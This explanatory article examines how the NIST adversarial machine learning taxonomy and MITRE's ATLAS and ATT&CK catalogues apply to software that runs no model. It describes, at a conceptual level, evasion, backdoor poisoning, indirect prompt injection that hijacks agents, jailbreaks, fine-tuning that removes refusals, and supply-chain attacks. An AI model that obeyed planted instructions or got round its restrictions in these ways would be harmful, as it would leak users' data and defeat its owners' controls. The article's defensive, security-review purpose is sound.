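# Machine learning threat taxonomies and the software components that run no model

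## What are attack catalogues, and which parts of an AI system are not the model?

A threat taxonomy, or attack catalogue, is an organised list of the ways attackers can harm a given kind of system. Security teams use one as a checklist, looking for a defence against each attack that applies to their product. Two of the best-known catalogues for machine learning come from American institutions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, sets out a taxonomy for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *ATLAS* (2026) is a database of attackers' methods that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, keeps up to date.

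Both draw heavily on research into attacks against trained models, so they are awkward to apply to much of the software around models. Suppose a team's program converts trained models from one file format to another. Because the program imports a machine learning library, company rules require the team to consult a catalogue. Half the entries apply only to a running model, for example, those where an attacker feeds the model misleading input or copies it by sending it queries. The converter never runs the models it handles, so the team could mark those entries "not applicable". It would still need to consider other attacks, because the program opens files from strangers and its output ends up in someone else's product.

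The focus on the model goes back to the research literature. In *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, Chen and Babar (2022) found 52 papers on security threats, of which 30 dealt with attacks on the model, 15 with attacks on data and only 7 with attacks on the surrounding system. That count is a few years old, and they did not claim to have found every paper. Still, *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes work on attacks against AI systems as "often model-centric or pipeline-centric", where the pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a working model.

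### How a model is trained, used and attacked

A machine learning model is a calculation with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. During training, an algorithm typically runs the calculation on many examples, compares the results with the right answers and nudges the parameters so as to shrink the error. For a spam filter, the examples are emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. The developers then fix the parameters and put the filter to work on new mail. Running a trained model on new input to get an output is called inference. (The word has a second use in this field, for attacks in which somebody infers a private fact. "Membership inference", below, is one of those.)

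Four attacks come up constantly.

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images of stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed limit signs.

Poisoning means corrupting a model's training data or parameters so that the model misbehaves. A spammer who can get mail into a filter's training set might send spam full of ordinary business words until the filter starts to block real business mail. Researchers had shown by 2008 that spam filters could be poisoned.

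Extraction means copying or reconstructing a model, usually by sending it many queries. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) describes a version in which the attacker repeatedly queries an online model and uses the answers to train a substitute that behaves like it. If a company sells house-price predictions, a rival could copy its model this way.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a clinic trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour has the disease.

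Poisoning happens during training. The other three attacks, in their textbook form, happen once the model is answering queries, so they look most out of place to the team with the converter.

### Two ways of arranging a catalogue

The rest of the vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security. NIST's glossary lists several definitions of an *asset*, the plainest being anything of value to a person or organisation. The converter's assets include its customers' models and any passwords on the machine where it runs. A *vulnerability*, in the same glossary, is a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit. For example, Pickle is a Python file format that can carry instructions which run as soon as a program loads the file. If the converter loads Pickle files without precautions, it has a vulnerability.

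Tidjon and Khomh use "vulnerability" more loosely, to include poisoning and evasion alongside ordinary bugs such as buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. It helps to distinguish these attacks from ordinary bugs because a programmer can usually fix a buffer overflow by correcting some lines of code, whereas a model is open to evasion because of what it learned, and there may be no faulty line to correct.

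A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, calls these the "why" and the "how". For example, the tactic "credential access" means trying to get account names and passwords, and one technique for it is dumping them from a computer's memory. In the converter's case, the tactic could be "execution", which ATLAS describes as trying to run malicious code, and the technique would be submitting a Pickle file with instructions hidden in it.

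ATT&CK and ATLAS therefore follow an attacker's steps. MITRE words each tactic as something the adversary is trying to do, such as gathering information for later operations or getting into a network. MITRE describes ATT&CK's tactics as unordered and notes that a single intrusion may not include all of them. By contrast, the Cyber Kill Chain, developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin, has ordered phases.

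The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks mainly by the property they violate: availability (whether people can use the system when they need it), integrity (whether it does what its owners intended) or privacy. It also has a few other headings. NIST and ATLAS can classify the same attack quite differently. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) matches entries across the two catalogues, including membership inference, which NIST lists under privacy compromises. ATLAS lists it under exfiltration, the theft of information, as something an attacker does through a model's query interface.

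For a component with no model, such as the converter, a catalogue that lists the steps of an attack is probably easier to start from. The converter has no predictions to corrupt, but an attacker can pass through it to reach a model that runs elsewhere, and a step-by-step catalogue can include that step.

### Tools, infrastructure and plugins

An attacker has a lot of software to pass through in an AI system. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University cyber security centre GCSCC, divides what goes into an AI system into five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure, an "AI core", deployment, and the integrations and interfaces that connect the system to people and other programs. The model is one part of the AI core, along with data and algorithms. Of the people Plexal and GCSCC consulted, 78% said their organisation had limited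 or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey had 18 responses from 13 organisations, too few to represent the industry, but it suggests that even people interested in the subject often lack a full list of their own components.

Much of this software does not run a model when it is used. The format converter is one of several tools that import a machine learning library to convert, label or store things. Converters exist because models come in many file formats. ATLAS alone mentions ONNX, HDF5, Pickle, PyTorch and TensorFlow files. People use labelling tools to mark up training examples, for instance by drawing boxes around the pedestrians in street photographs. But some converters run the model once on a dummy input to record its operations, and some labelling tools use a model to suggest labels, so a team has to check what its own version does rather than go by the product category.

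Infrastructure serves a whole organisation and holds many models at once. A model registry stores successive versions of trained models and records which version is approved for use. An experiment tracker logs the settings and results of training runs. A notebook server lets researchers write and run code in a web browser. That code may train a model, but the server's own job is to pass code and results back and forth. ATLAS lists all three as places an attacker may move to after getting into a network. Tidjon and Khomh examined 854 machine learning code repositories and include Notebook, TensorFlow and OpenCV among those where vulnerabilities were most prominent.

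Tool servers and plugins provide services to a model that somebody else runs. An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a language model, chooses actions and carries them out by calling outside services. A tool server provides such services. It might look up a calendar entry or search a database, then return the result as text. It is built like an ordinary web service, but a language model reads the text it returns and may act on it. Plexal and GCSCC count agent ecosystems among their "grey zones", where control and accountability are unclear, because third-party plugins can bring in components that nobody has verified.

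### Learned rules that ship as ordinary code

Products of build-time machine learning are harder to classify. Their developers use learning only while making the software, and ship the result as fixed rules, constants or tables. The finished product may contain no machine learning library or model file. Attackers have long targeted such products. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against systems that generated worm signatures, the patterns a filter uses to recognise self-spreading malicious programs. A signature is a fixed rule, but a learning algorithm can produce it, and an attacker can mislead that algorithm.

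The decision tree is the clearest borderline case. It is a model made of yes-or-no questions about the input. Each answer leads to another question or to a final result, and training selects the questions and their cut-off values. *A model-driven approach for a new generation of adaptive libraries* (2018) describes a program that reads the rules from a trained tree, writes them as if-then-else statements in C++ and compiles them into CLBlast, a library of matrix routines. *Network Intrusion Detection System in a Light Bulb* (2022) does much the same for a detector of network attacks, so that it fits on a tiny processor. One of the resulting lines tests whether a port number is at most 80.5. Hardly any programmer would write that cut-off by hand, because port numbers are whole numbers, but it is typical of a training algorithm, which can place a cut-off halfway between two values.

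A decision tree written as ordinary code is still a model in every respect that matters to an attacker. In the "if-else trees" that *WCDT* (2025) analyses, each question in the tree becomes an if-statement, with the left branch in the if-block and the right branch in the else-block, so the code carries out the tree's decisions. *Profile Guided Optimization without Profiles* (2021) instead stores each tree inside the LLVM compiler as a flat list, which a small interpreter walks through. The main difference is whether the cut-offs are in a list or in the code, so it would be strange to say that the compiler contains a model and the light bulb does not.

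Attacks on trees carry over for the same reason. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, defined evasion as finding, for a given input, the nearest other input that the classifier treats differently. They used an optimisation program to find the exact nearest one for ensembles, which combine the votes of many trees, and found the ensembles "extremely susceptible" on a digit recognition task. Nothing in that definition depends on how the trees are stored. More recently, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found XGBoost, a popular kind of tree ensemble, highly susceptible to an attack that searches at random and needs only the classifier's scores. Retraining on attacked examples helped, but in one test accuracy was still only 32% under a moderate change to the inputs and 7% under a larger one. A single exported tree should be easier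 to study than an ensemble, since anyone with the code can read off the cut-offs. (Whether an intruder can change the relevant values and still carry out the intrusion is a separate question.)

Learned tables raise a privacy problem too. A tokenizer cuts text into the units, called tokens, that a language model works with. Developers usually build its vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of training text. AI companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can check bills charged by the token, and a program that only counts tokens runs no language model. Yet *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) showed that the vocabulary gives evidence about which datasets went into the training text.

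Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain the leak with a simple model. A string $t$ enters the vocabulary if its count in the training text reaches some threshold $\theta$. If the dataset $D$ was part of that text, the condition is

$$f_{\text{rest}}(t) + f_D(t) \ge \theta,$$

where $f_{\text{rest}}(t)$ is the string's count in everything else and $f_D(t)$ its count in $D$. A common string passes the threshold with or without $D$, so its presence reveals little. A string that is rare elsewhere but frequent in $D$ may pass only because of $D$. Real byte-pair encoding is messier than this, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

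The best attack by Tong and colleagues scored an AUC of 0.771 on a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of members from non-members. That is a real signal, but too weak to establish whether any one dataset is a member. Jain and colleagues improved on the method while training at most 20 comparison tokenizers instead of 96, though their results were more mixed when the attacker could tolerate very few false alarms.

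The EU's AI Act draws a similar boundary. It is not meant to cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). People did not define the 80.5, so this exemption does not cover an exported tree. That does not by itself make the tree an AI system in law, and the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) contain no exhaustive list to check it against.

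Checking whether the shipped product applies something learned to the inputs it receives is a better test for a security team than looking for a model file. If developers used learning to choose a buffer size and shipped the number as a constant, evasion attacks don't apply because the number takes no input. The detector in the light bulb reads network traffic, some of which attackers write, so the team should review the evasion entries as they would for any other model.

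## What does the NIST taxonomy classify, and what does it leave out?

Once a team knows whether its product uses anything learned from data, it still has to work out which catalogue entries are relevant. In the NIST taxonomy, that depends mostly on what an attacker can control.

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a joint draft by NIST and MITRE, preceded the 2025 edition, NIST AI 100-2e2025. In March 2023, Vassilev and colleagues replaced the 2019 draft with the one that began the present series. All these documents are about adversarial machine learning, which the 2025 glossary defines as attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems. Most of what the taxonomy includes or omits follows from that phrase.

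### Five ways to sort an attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

The two types of system are predictive AI, such as a spam filter or a model that estimates house prices, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The main stages are training and deployment. All attacks on a predictive model's training count as poisoning, whether the attacker tampers with data, labels, parameters or code. Evasion and privacy attacks happen after deployment.

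The goals are the availability, integrity and privacy violations described earlier. Privacy violations include stealing the model itself, which computer security specialists would usually call a breach of confidentiality. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means bypassing the owner's restrictions on a model. An example is persuading a chatbot to give instructions that its developers trained it to refuse.

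The NIST taxonomy also classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to send queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Someone who reads an exported decision tree in a product's code knows the whole model but not its training data, so the attack is gray-box under this scheme.

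### How a capability and a goal fix an attack

The taxonomy lists six capabilities that an attacker of predictive AI may have. These include control over some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code of the learning algorithm, or the "testing data", which here includes the inputs that a deployed model receives. They also include query access, which lets the attacker send the model inputs and see its answers.

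The sixth capability, "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who can supply training examples but can't choose their labels. Malware detection often works this way. Anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine whether it is labeled malicious in the training data.

A capability and a goal together leave only a few possible attacks. Take somebody who has query access to the house-price model and nothing else. If the goal is to make the service slow, the matching entry is an energy-latency attack, which uses inputs that demand unusually heavy computation. If the goal is a wrong price, the entry is black-box evasion. If the goal is to learn something secret, there are four entries, one for stealing the model and three for learning about its training data. The scheme for predictive AI looks like this:

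| What the attacker has | To disrupt availability | To violate integrity | To compromise privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of training data | Data poisoning | Targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning | |
| Control of training data, but not of labels | Clean-label poisoning | Clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoor | |
| Control of the model | Model poisoning | Model poisoning | |
| Control of test data | | Evasion | |
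| Control of source code | | Backdoor poisoning | |
| Query access | Energy-latency attack | Black-box evasion | Model extraction, data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference |

(Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs. Data reconstruction recovers the content of training records. Property inference finds out something about the training data as a whole, such as what share of a clinic's patients smoke.)

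The grid simplifies in two places. Backdoor poisoning normally needs two capabilities. In the first such attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels, so that the classifier learned to associate the patch with the wrong answer. To use the backdoor, an attacker must later get the patch into an image given to the deployed classifier. An empty cell also doesn't mean the combination is harmless. The privacy column has nothing in the training-data row, but Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which poisoning the training data made property inference more effective.

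For generative AI, the taxonomy lists four attacker capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, query access, and resource control, meaning control over documents, web pages or other material the model takes in while running. Resource control makes indirect prompt injection possible, where an attacker plants instructions in something a language model will later read. The attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. A planted instruction might tell a chatbot that it is not allowed to use its search function (availability), make it summarise a source wrongly (integrity), or get an email assistant to forward private messages (privacy). The index therefore lists indirect prompt injection under all three goals.

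The taxonomy also divides misuse attacks by what the attacker can access or control. An attacker with query access can use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's restrictions. An attacker who controls the model can use "fine-tuning circumvention", further training that removes the model's tendency to refuse.

Source code control is missing from the generative list, which is a little odd because generative models depend on software libraries just as predictive ones do.

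### Where NIST draws the line

In the introduction to the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues write that many AI systems are susceptible both to adversarial machine learning attacks and to "attacks that more closely resemble traditional cybersecurity attacks", including attacks on the platforms where the systems run. They focus the taxonomy on adversarial machine learning and consider the other attacks "to be within the scope of traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". The taxonomy also leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy.

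The most obvious threat to the format converter is a Pickle file that runs hidden commands on the converter's machine. This attack falls outside the taxonomy because it exploits the way a program loads files and would work just as well if the file held no model.

Other cases are less clear-cut. Under model extraction, Vassilev and colleagues include two methods that have little to do with statistics. One recovers simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals a device gives off. The other extracts a larger network using Rowhammer, which disturbs a computer's memory chips from an ordinary program. Their section on data poisoning describes attackers buying internet domains that a public dataset links to, then replacing the content. Buying a domain is not a machine learning technique, but the attack works because a model learns from the new content.

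An attack can take a quite conventional route. The NIST taxonomy seems to include it mostly because of its result: a corrupted model, a wrong output, or a leak of information the model holds or can access.

Even that rule doesn't predict every case. An intruder who copies a model file out of a registry gets the exact parameters, which is more than most extraction attacks achieve. The glossary defines model extraction broadly enough to include this theft, but the section on extraction discusses only queries and side channels (indirect clues such as timing or power use). A team that runs a registry would find much there about limiting queries to a model but almost nothing about controlling who can download the files.

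### One entry for the whole supply chain

The gap between heading and content is widest for the supply chain, meaning the outside code, data, models, hardware and services that people use to build a system. The 2025 edition's section on it begins broadly, with Vassilev and colleagues reasoning that AI is software and so inherits many weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain, such as reliance on other people's code. AI development also adds new dependencies: collecting and scoring data, adapting models made by other companies, and connecting outside plugins.

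The index has only one entry, "Model Poisoning" (NISTAML.051), under the heading "Supply Chain Attacks" (NISTAML.05). Vassilev and colleagues give the reason at the end of the section's opening paragraph. They call all of these supply chain risks critical, but the taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical properties of machine learning. A tampered library or a hostile plugin is usually an ordinary software attack, so the taxonomy leaves it out.

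The remaining threat is a supplier who offers a maliciously designed model. It is serious partly because a backdoor can survive further training by the customer, and partly because people often can't audit a model's parameters as they can open source code. But it is one of several threats in the same paragraph.

The index doesn't quite match the text, even on the taxonomy's own subject. The supply chain section has parts on both data poisoning and model poisoning, but the index lists data poisoning only under availability and integrity. The index for predictive AI also has a supply chain heading, although the chapter on predictive AI has no such section. Model poisoning has three numbers, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain, whereas data poisoning has the same number wherever it appears. The index also omits two numbers that appear in the text, NISTAML.016 and .017,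 which cover attacks on availability through indirect prompt injection.

These are small faults in a long document, and they matter only to someone who uses the index as a checklist. That reader could easily conclude that a component has no supply chain problem if it neither contains nor accepts a trained model. But an attacker could take over a small library that the converter imports and add code that steals the machine's passwords. The section's opening paragraph covers this attack in general terms, under reliance on third-party code, but no entry in the index does.

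### The entries closest to components without a model

Three parts of the taxonomy come close to covering software that runs no model: source code control, resource control, and an entry called "Compromising connected resources".

The NIST taxonomy defines source code control as an attacker's ability to modify the code of the learning algorithm, "such as the random number generator or any third-party libraries". This capability extends to non-model components, since a machine learning library is one. However, the only attack the taxonomy links to it is backdoor poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues consider a particular danger when an organisation outsources its training. The taxonomy therefore has a category for altering a training library so that every model it produces has a backdoor, but none for using the same access to alter the same library to steal passwords.

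The glossary describes resource control as control over an outside resource that a model consumes during inference, and the text that a tool server returns fits this description. The 2025 edition mentions AgentDojo, a set of tests for attacks in which data returned by outside tools hijacks an agent. So a company that runs a calendar lookup for other people's agents should take the entries on indirect prompt injection seriously, even though it has no model. The taxonomy explains how planted text affects the model and what the model's owner can do about it, but it has little on how an attacker would get the text into the calendar service or what the calendar company should do.

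"Compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039) means using prompt injection to make a generative system leak private information from resources it is allowed to read. Its name is the most misleading of the three, because it sounds like an attack on the databases and mailboxes around a model. In one of the examples, an assistant built into an email program forwards messages to the attacker. In another, a model sends a user's uploaded data to a web address that the attacker controls. NISTAML.039 doesn't apply if an attacker gets into the same mailbox with a stolen password and steals the same messages.

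The entry is also listed only under privacy. Vassilev and colleagues discuss other harm to connected systems, such as when an attacker gets an agent to run hostile database commands, but they discuss it as a violation of integrity through direct prompting. A team that maintains a database behind an agent would have to look under both privacy and integrity.

In each of these cases, the attack corrupts or misleads a model. The taxonomy includes a component without a model when that component helps an attacker reach someone else's model. The component's developers can still use the list of attacker capabilities by checking whether an attacker could gain each one through their software.

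### Is this a sensible boundary?

There is a good case for leaving ordinary software attacks out of the NIST taxonomy. Adversarial machine learning is a coherent subject, and its defences differ in kind from ordinary security fixes. Vassilev and colleagues describe most defences against attacks on models as empirical, adopted because they seem to work and liable to fail against the next attack. The field is also large already. They counted more than 11,354 papers on it between 2021 and July 2024, and they present a selection of the most studied and currently effective attacks. Adding every way to break into a web server would make the document much longer and duplicate catalogues that other people maintain.

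The NIST taxonomy describes its terminology as a starting point and does not suggest that its list is enough to secure a system. It says that managing the security of AI will mean combining defences from adversarial machine learning with good practice in ordinary software security. The 2025 edition cites studies of real vulnerabilities which suggest that defenders should consider the whole attack surface, including software, networks and storage. This advice is about defending a system, and it is compatible with a taxonomy that covers only part of that work.

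The argument against the boundary is that teams may use the taxonomy's numbered index as a checklist. Cisco, two of whose employees co-wrote the 2025 edition, explained in a blog post that the new index makes it easier for other documents to refer to individual techniques, and so makes the taxonomy more practical for security staff. But a spreadsheet built from the index has no row for a malicious Pickle file or a hijacked library, and it omits the scope statement, which appears only in the introduction. The converter's developers could correctly mark every row "not applicable" and mistakenly believe they had reviewed their program's security. How often teams make this mistake is unclear.

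The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues more broadly that organisations face a fragmented set of frameworks, each a partial solution, and it notes NIST's caveat that the terminology is not exhaustive. Cisco had a reason to stress the gaps because it was promoting a more comprehensive framework of its own. But the point about partial solutions is hard to dispute, since NIST acknowledges in its scope statement that its taxonomy is partial.

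A more serious difficulty is that the two fields may not cover every threat between them. The scope statement leaves whatever isn't adversarial machine learning to traditional cybersecurity, but near the end of the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues raise the possibility that some considerations for AI security fall outside both. Tool servers seem a likely place to look for these. If an attacker plants instructions in a calendar entry, the text doesn't harm the server, which stores and returns it as designed, so a conventional security review may find no bug. The harm happens inside a model that belongs to another company. NIST has an entry for the attack on the model, but a traditional catalogue may not have one for the server's role in it.

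The boundary seems defensible on balance, though the supply chain heading seems the part most worth changing. NIST could keep ordinary software attacks out of the taxonomy and still add an entry under that heading that refers readers to a suitable catalogue of them. The current scope statement doesn't name such a catalogue.

### The draft of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft successor, NIST SP 2400-102 E2026. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and the defences against them, and it adds an index of these attacks alongside the general one. The 2025 edition has only an unnumbered, two-paragraph section on the security of agents, which describes research on the subject as still in its early stages.

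A separate index should make attacks on agents easier to cite, and it may benefit people who build tools, since agents need tools to act. But the announcement mentions neither tools nor supply chains, and it gives no reason to think that the single supply chain entry has grown or that attacks on the surrounding platform are now in scope.

The most visible change is that the draft replaces the "AI" of earlier editions with "SI", which NIST spells out as "Super Intelligence". This looks like a change of name more than of subject. On the draft's web page, Vassilev and colleagues present it as building on the earlier series. The abstract there is close to the 2025 abstract with "SI" in place of "AI", and the keywords still include "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot".

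Other American agencies have also adopted the term. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) describes an "SI agent" system as typically consisting of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. That definition includes software that runs no model, so it would help if NIST used it in the taxonomy. That alone wouldn't be enough, because the 2025 edition already defines an agent as a software system built around a model and still classifies attacks on agents by what happens to the model.

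The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026, so anyone can still request an entry for hijacked libraries or tool servers.

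## How do MITRE ATLAS and ATT&CK divide attacks on AI systems between them?

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, while ATLAS covers attacks on AI. That division was fairly clear until 2026, when MITRE began adding attacks on AI to ATT&CK as well. Both catalogues already have an entry for hijacked libraries, and a team whose software runs no model will usually need parts of both.

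### The ATT&CK matrix

MITRE presents ATT&CK as a matrix with one column for each tactic. Each cell is a technique, and many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. For example, phishing is a technique in the "initial access" column, and emailing the victim a malicious attachment is one of its sub-techniques. Every technique has a number, such as T1566 for phishing.

ATT&CK has separate matrices for company networks ("Enterprise"), mobile phones and industrial control systems. The Enterprise matrix is the relevant one for most software around models. According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of that matrix has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. It also catalogues 178 groups of attackers and 842 pieces of software, so a defender can look up who has used a technique and with what tools. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world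 observations".

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK and calls the two complementary, but ATLAS has a looser standard of evidence than ATT&CK. It is based on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system to test it (MITRE, 2023).

### The sixteen tactics of ATLAS

MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with a catalogue of 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The proportion is the same in the July 2026 data. The table below roughly follows the order of an attack. MITRE uses "AI artifacts" to mean models, datasets and the files and software that go with them.

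| ATLAS tactic | Taken over from ATT&CK? | The attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Yes | Find out how the target organisation uses AI |
| Resource development | Yes | Obtain artifacts, accounts or infrastructure for the attack |
| Initial access | Yes | Get into the AI system |
| AI model access | No | Reach a model, directly or indirectly |
| Execution | Yes | Run malicious code embedded in AI artifacts or software |
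| Persistence | Yes | Keep a foothold, for example through an altered model |
| Privilege escalation | Yes | Gain higher permissions |
| Defense evasion | Yes | Avoid detection by security software that uses AI |
| Credential access | Yes | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Yes | Learn about the AI environment from inside |
| Lateral movement | Yes | Move on to other systems, such as a model registry |
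| Collection | Yes | Gather AI artifacts and related information |
| AI attack staging | No | Prepare an attack on a particular model |
| Command and control | Yes | Communicate with compromised AI systems |
| Exfiltration | Yes | Get stolen artifacts or information out |
| Impact | Yes | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy AI systems and data |

AI model access covers an attacker querying a model over the internet, using a product that contains a model, or obtaining the complete model. MITRE also includes access to the physical place where a model's data is collected, since somebody who can put a sticker on a road sign can influence a car's vision system without touching a computer.

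AI attack staging is preparation for an attack on a model. Someone who wants a wrong answer from the house-price service might train a substitute model, search for inputs that mislead it, and then check whether these also mislead the real one. The attacker can do much of this on their own computer, which makes it difficult for the victim to prevent.

MITRE adapted the other 14 tactics to different degrees. It describes privilege escalation and credential access without mentioning AI, but its description of persistence includes leaving behind poisoned training data, which would be unusual in an ordinary account of a break-in.

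A tactic that ATLAS takes from ATT&CK can also contain techniques that need a model. Exfiltration has one technique for getting private information out through a model's query interface (AML.T0024) and another called "Exfiltration via Cyber Means" (AML.T0025). The theft of a model file from a registry fits most naturally under the second, but ATLAS describes that technique in a single sentence and links to ATT&CK's exfiltration tactic for the methods.

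MITRE also gives each ATLAS technique one or more platform tags: "Predictive AI", "Generative AI", "Agentic AI" and "Enterprise". The technique for evading a model is tagged only "Predictive AI", and the one for using a stolen account is tagged only "Enterprise" and links to the matching ATT&CK technique. If a team assessing a component with no model kept only the "Enterprise" entries, it would miss some that it needs, including the main entry on the supply chain.

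### Two entries for supply chain compromise

That entry is AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), which MITRE limits to the "unique portions" of the AI supply chain. It began with hardware, software, data and models, and now has six branches:

- *Hardware* covers tampering with the chips and devices on which models run.
- *AI software* covers the libraries used to build models, the tools that developers use to manage them, and the other packages on which these depend. An attacker might take over a legitimate package, or publish a malicious one under a similar name.
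- *Data* includes public datasets and private ones. MITRE mentions outside labelling services as a weak point, because an attacker who changes the labels there poisons the dataset.
- *Model* covers models that an organisation downloads and then adapts. The attacker may have trained a backdoor into the model or simply put ordinary malware in the file.
- *Container registry* is about stores of container images, which package a program together with everything it needs to run. An attacker replaces an image with an altered one of the same name, and automated systems then fetch it.
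- *AI agent tool*, which MITRE added in March 2026, covers malicious or compromised tools that an agent can call.

ATT&CK's Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) covers tampering with a product or its delivery before the customer receives it. It has long had three branches: software dependencies and development tools, finished software, and hardware. T1195 therefore separates a library that developers build into their own program from a finished program that the customer installs, whereas ATLAS puts AI packages of both kinds under "AI software". ATLAS also has separate branches for data and models, which T1195 lacks.

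Which entry fits a hijacked library depends on what the library is for. If the converter imports PyTorch and an attacker has taken over a package that PyTorch depends on, AML.T0010 fits exactly. If the hijacked library only compresses files, it is hardly a unique portion of the AI supply chain, and T1195 is the better match, even though the attacker might steal the same passwords in either case.

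The difference matters most for data. Suppose an attacker bribes someone at a labelling company to mark certain pedestrians as lamp posts. Nobody altered any code or hardware, so none of the three ATT&CK branches describes the attack. AML.T0010 describes it directly, so it is useful to a company that makes labelling tools, even if those tools run no model.

It would help if the two entries referred to each other. Many ATLAS techniques link to an ATT&CK counterpart, but AML.T0010 has no such link in the July 2026 data. It also has all three AI tags but lacks "Enterprise", which is questionable because its software branch explicitly includes developers' tools, many of which run no model. "Malicious Package" (AML.T0011.001), which covers the victim importing the package, has only the "Enterprise" tag. A team that sorted by tag could easily find the technique for one part of the attack and miss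 the other.

### How fast ATLAS has grown

ATLAS launched in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 13 case studies. By September 2025, version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide that takes its figures from MITRE's change log, lists 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies for November 2025. The May 2026 data (MITRE, 2026) has 101 techniques. That count almost certainly excludes sub-techniques, since techniques and sub-techniques together already totaled 140 in November.

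The number of techniques rose by about half in eight months. The number of tactics doesn't measure growth well, because it went from 16 to 15 and back to 16. The current entries for privilege escalation and credential access date from October 2023, and the one for lateral movement dates from October 2025. MITRE seems to have dropped some of the imported tactics after launch and restored them later.

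Much of the recent growth in ATLAS concerns AI agents. In September 2025 MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques developed with the security company Zenity, most of them about agents. Cunningham and Dotter (May 2026) reported in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with MITRE's industry partners had helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and had extended the coverage of agents and language models. Recent entries include making an agent do pointless work to drive up the victim's bills, and collecting the configuration files that list an agent's tools.

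Some of these entries apply to software without a model. "Credentials from AI Agent Configuration", for example, covers finding passwords or access keys in an agent's settings. An attacker who can read the settings file doesn't need to query the model. Another addition, from July 2026, covers changes to the template that a program uses to assemble a language model's input. Some file formats store this template beside the model's parameters, so an attacker could give the model hidden instructions without changing any parameters. A converter that copies such templates would copy the hidden instructions too.

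ATLAS now also changes more often than ATT&CK. Cunningham and Dotter report that it has moved to monthly releases, whereas MITRE's *Version History* shows that the main ATT&CK releases have come out every April and October since 2023. ATT&CK is much more stable in size, too. Its Enterprise matrix went from 222 techniques in April 2026 to 227 in October. A team that reviews its product against ATLAS should therefore record which month's data it used, because later releases may add relevant entries.

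### What the maturity label measures

As the catalogue grew, MITRE added a label for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. The label has three values:

- *Feasible* means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- *Realized* means that a real attacker has used it in a real incident.

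MITRE introduced the label in September 2025, and Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users sort the matrix by it. The label helps users tell laboratory results from common crimes, which appear side by side because the catalogue accepts demonstrations. Membership inference, for instance, is only Feasible, while embedding malware in a model file is Realized. Among the branches of AML.T0010, hardware is Feasible, the container registry is Demonstrated, and the other four are Realized.

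I expect many teams to start with the Realized entries, which is probably reasonable as long as they don't treat the label as a measure of risk.

There is reason to be cautious about ATLAS's labels. "Deepfake-Assisted Phishing" (AML.T0052.001) is labelled Feasible, but by MITRE's own definitions it should be Realized, because its description refers to extensive real campaigns and its references include a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

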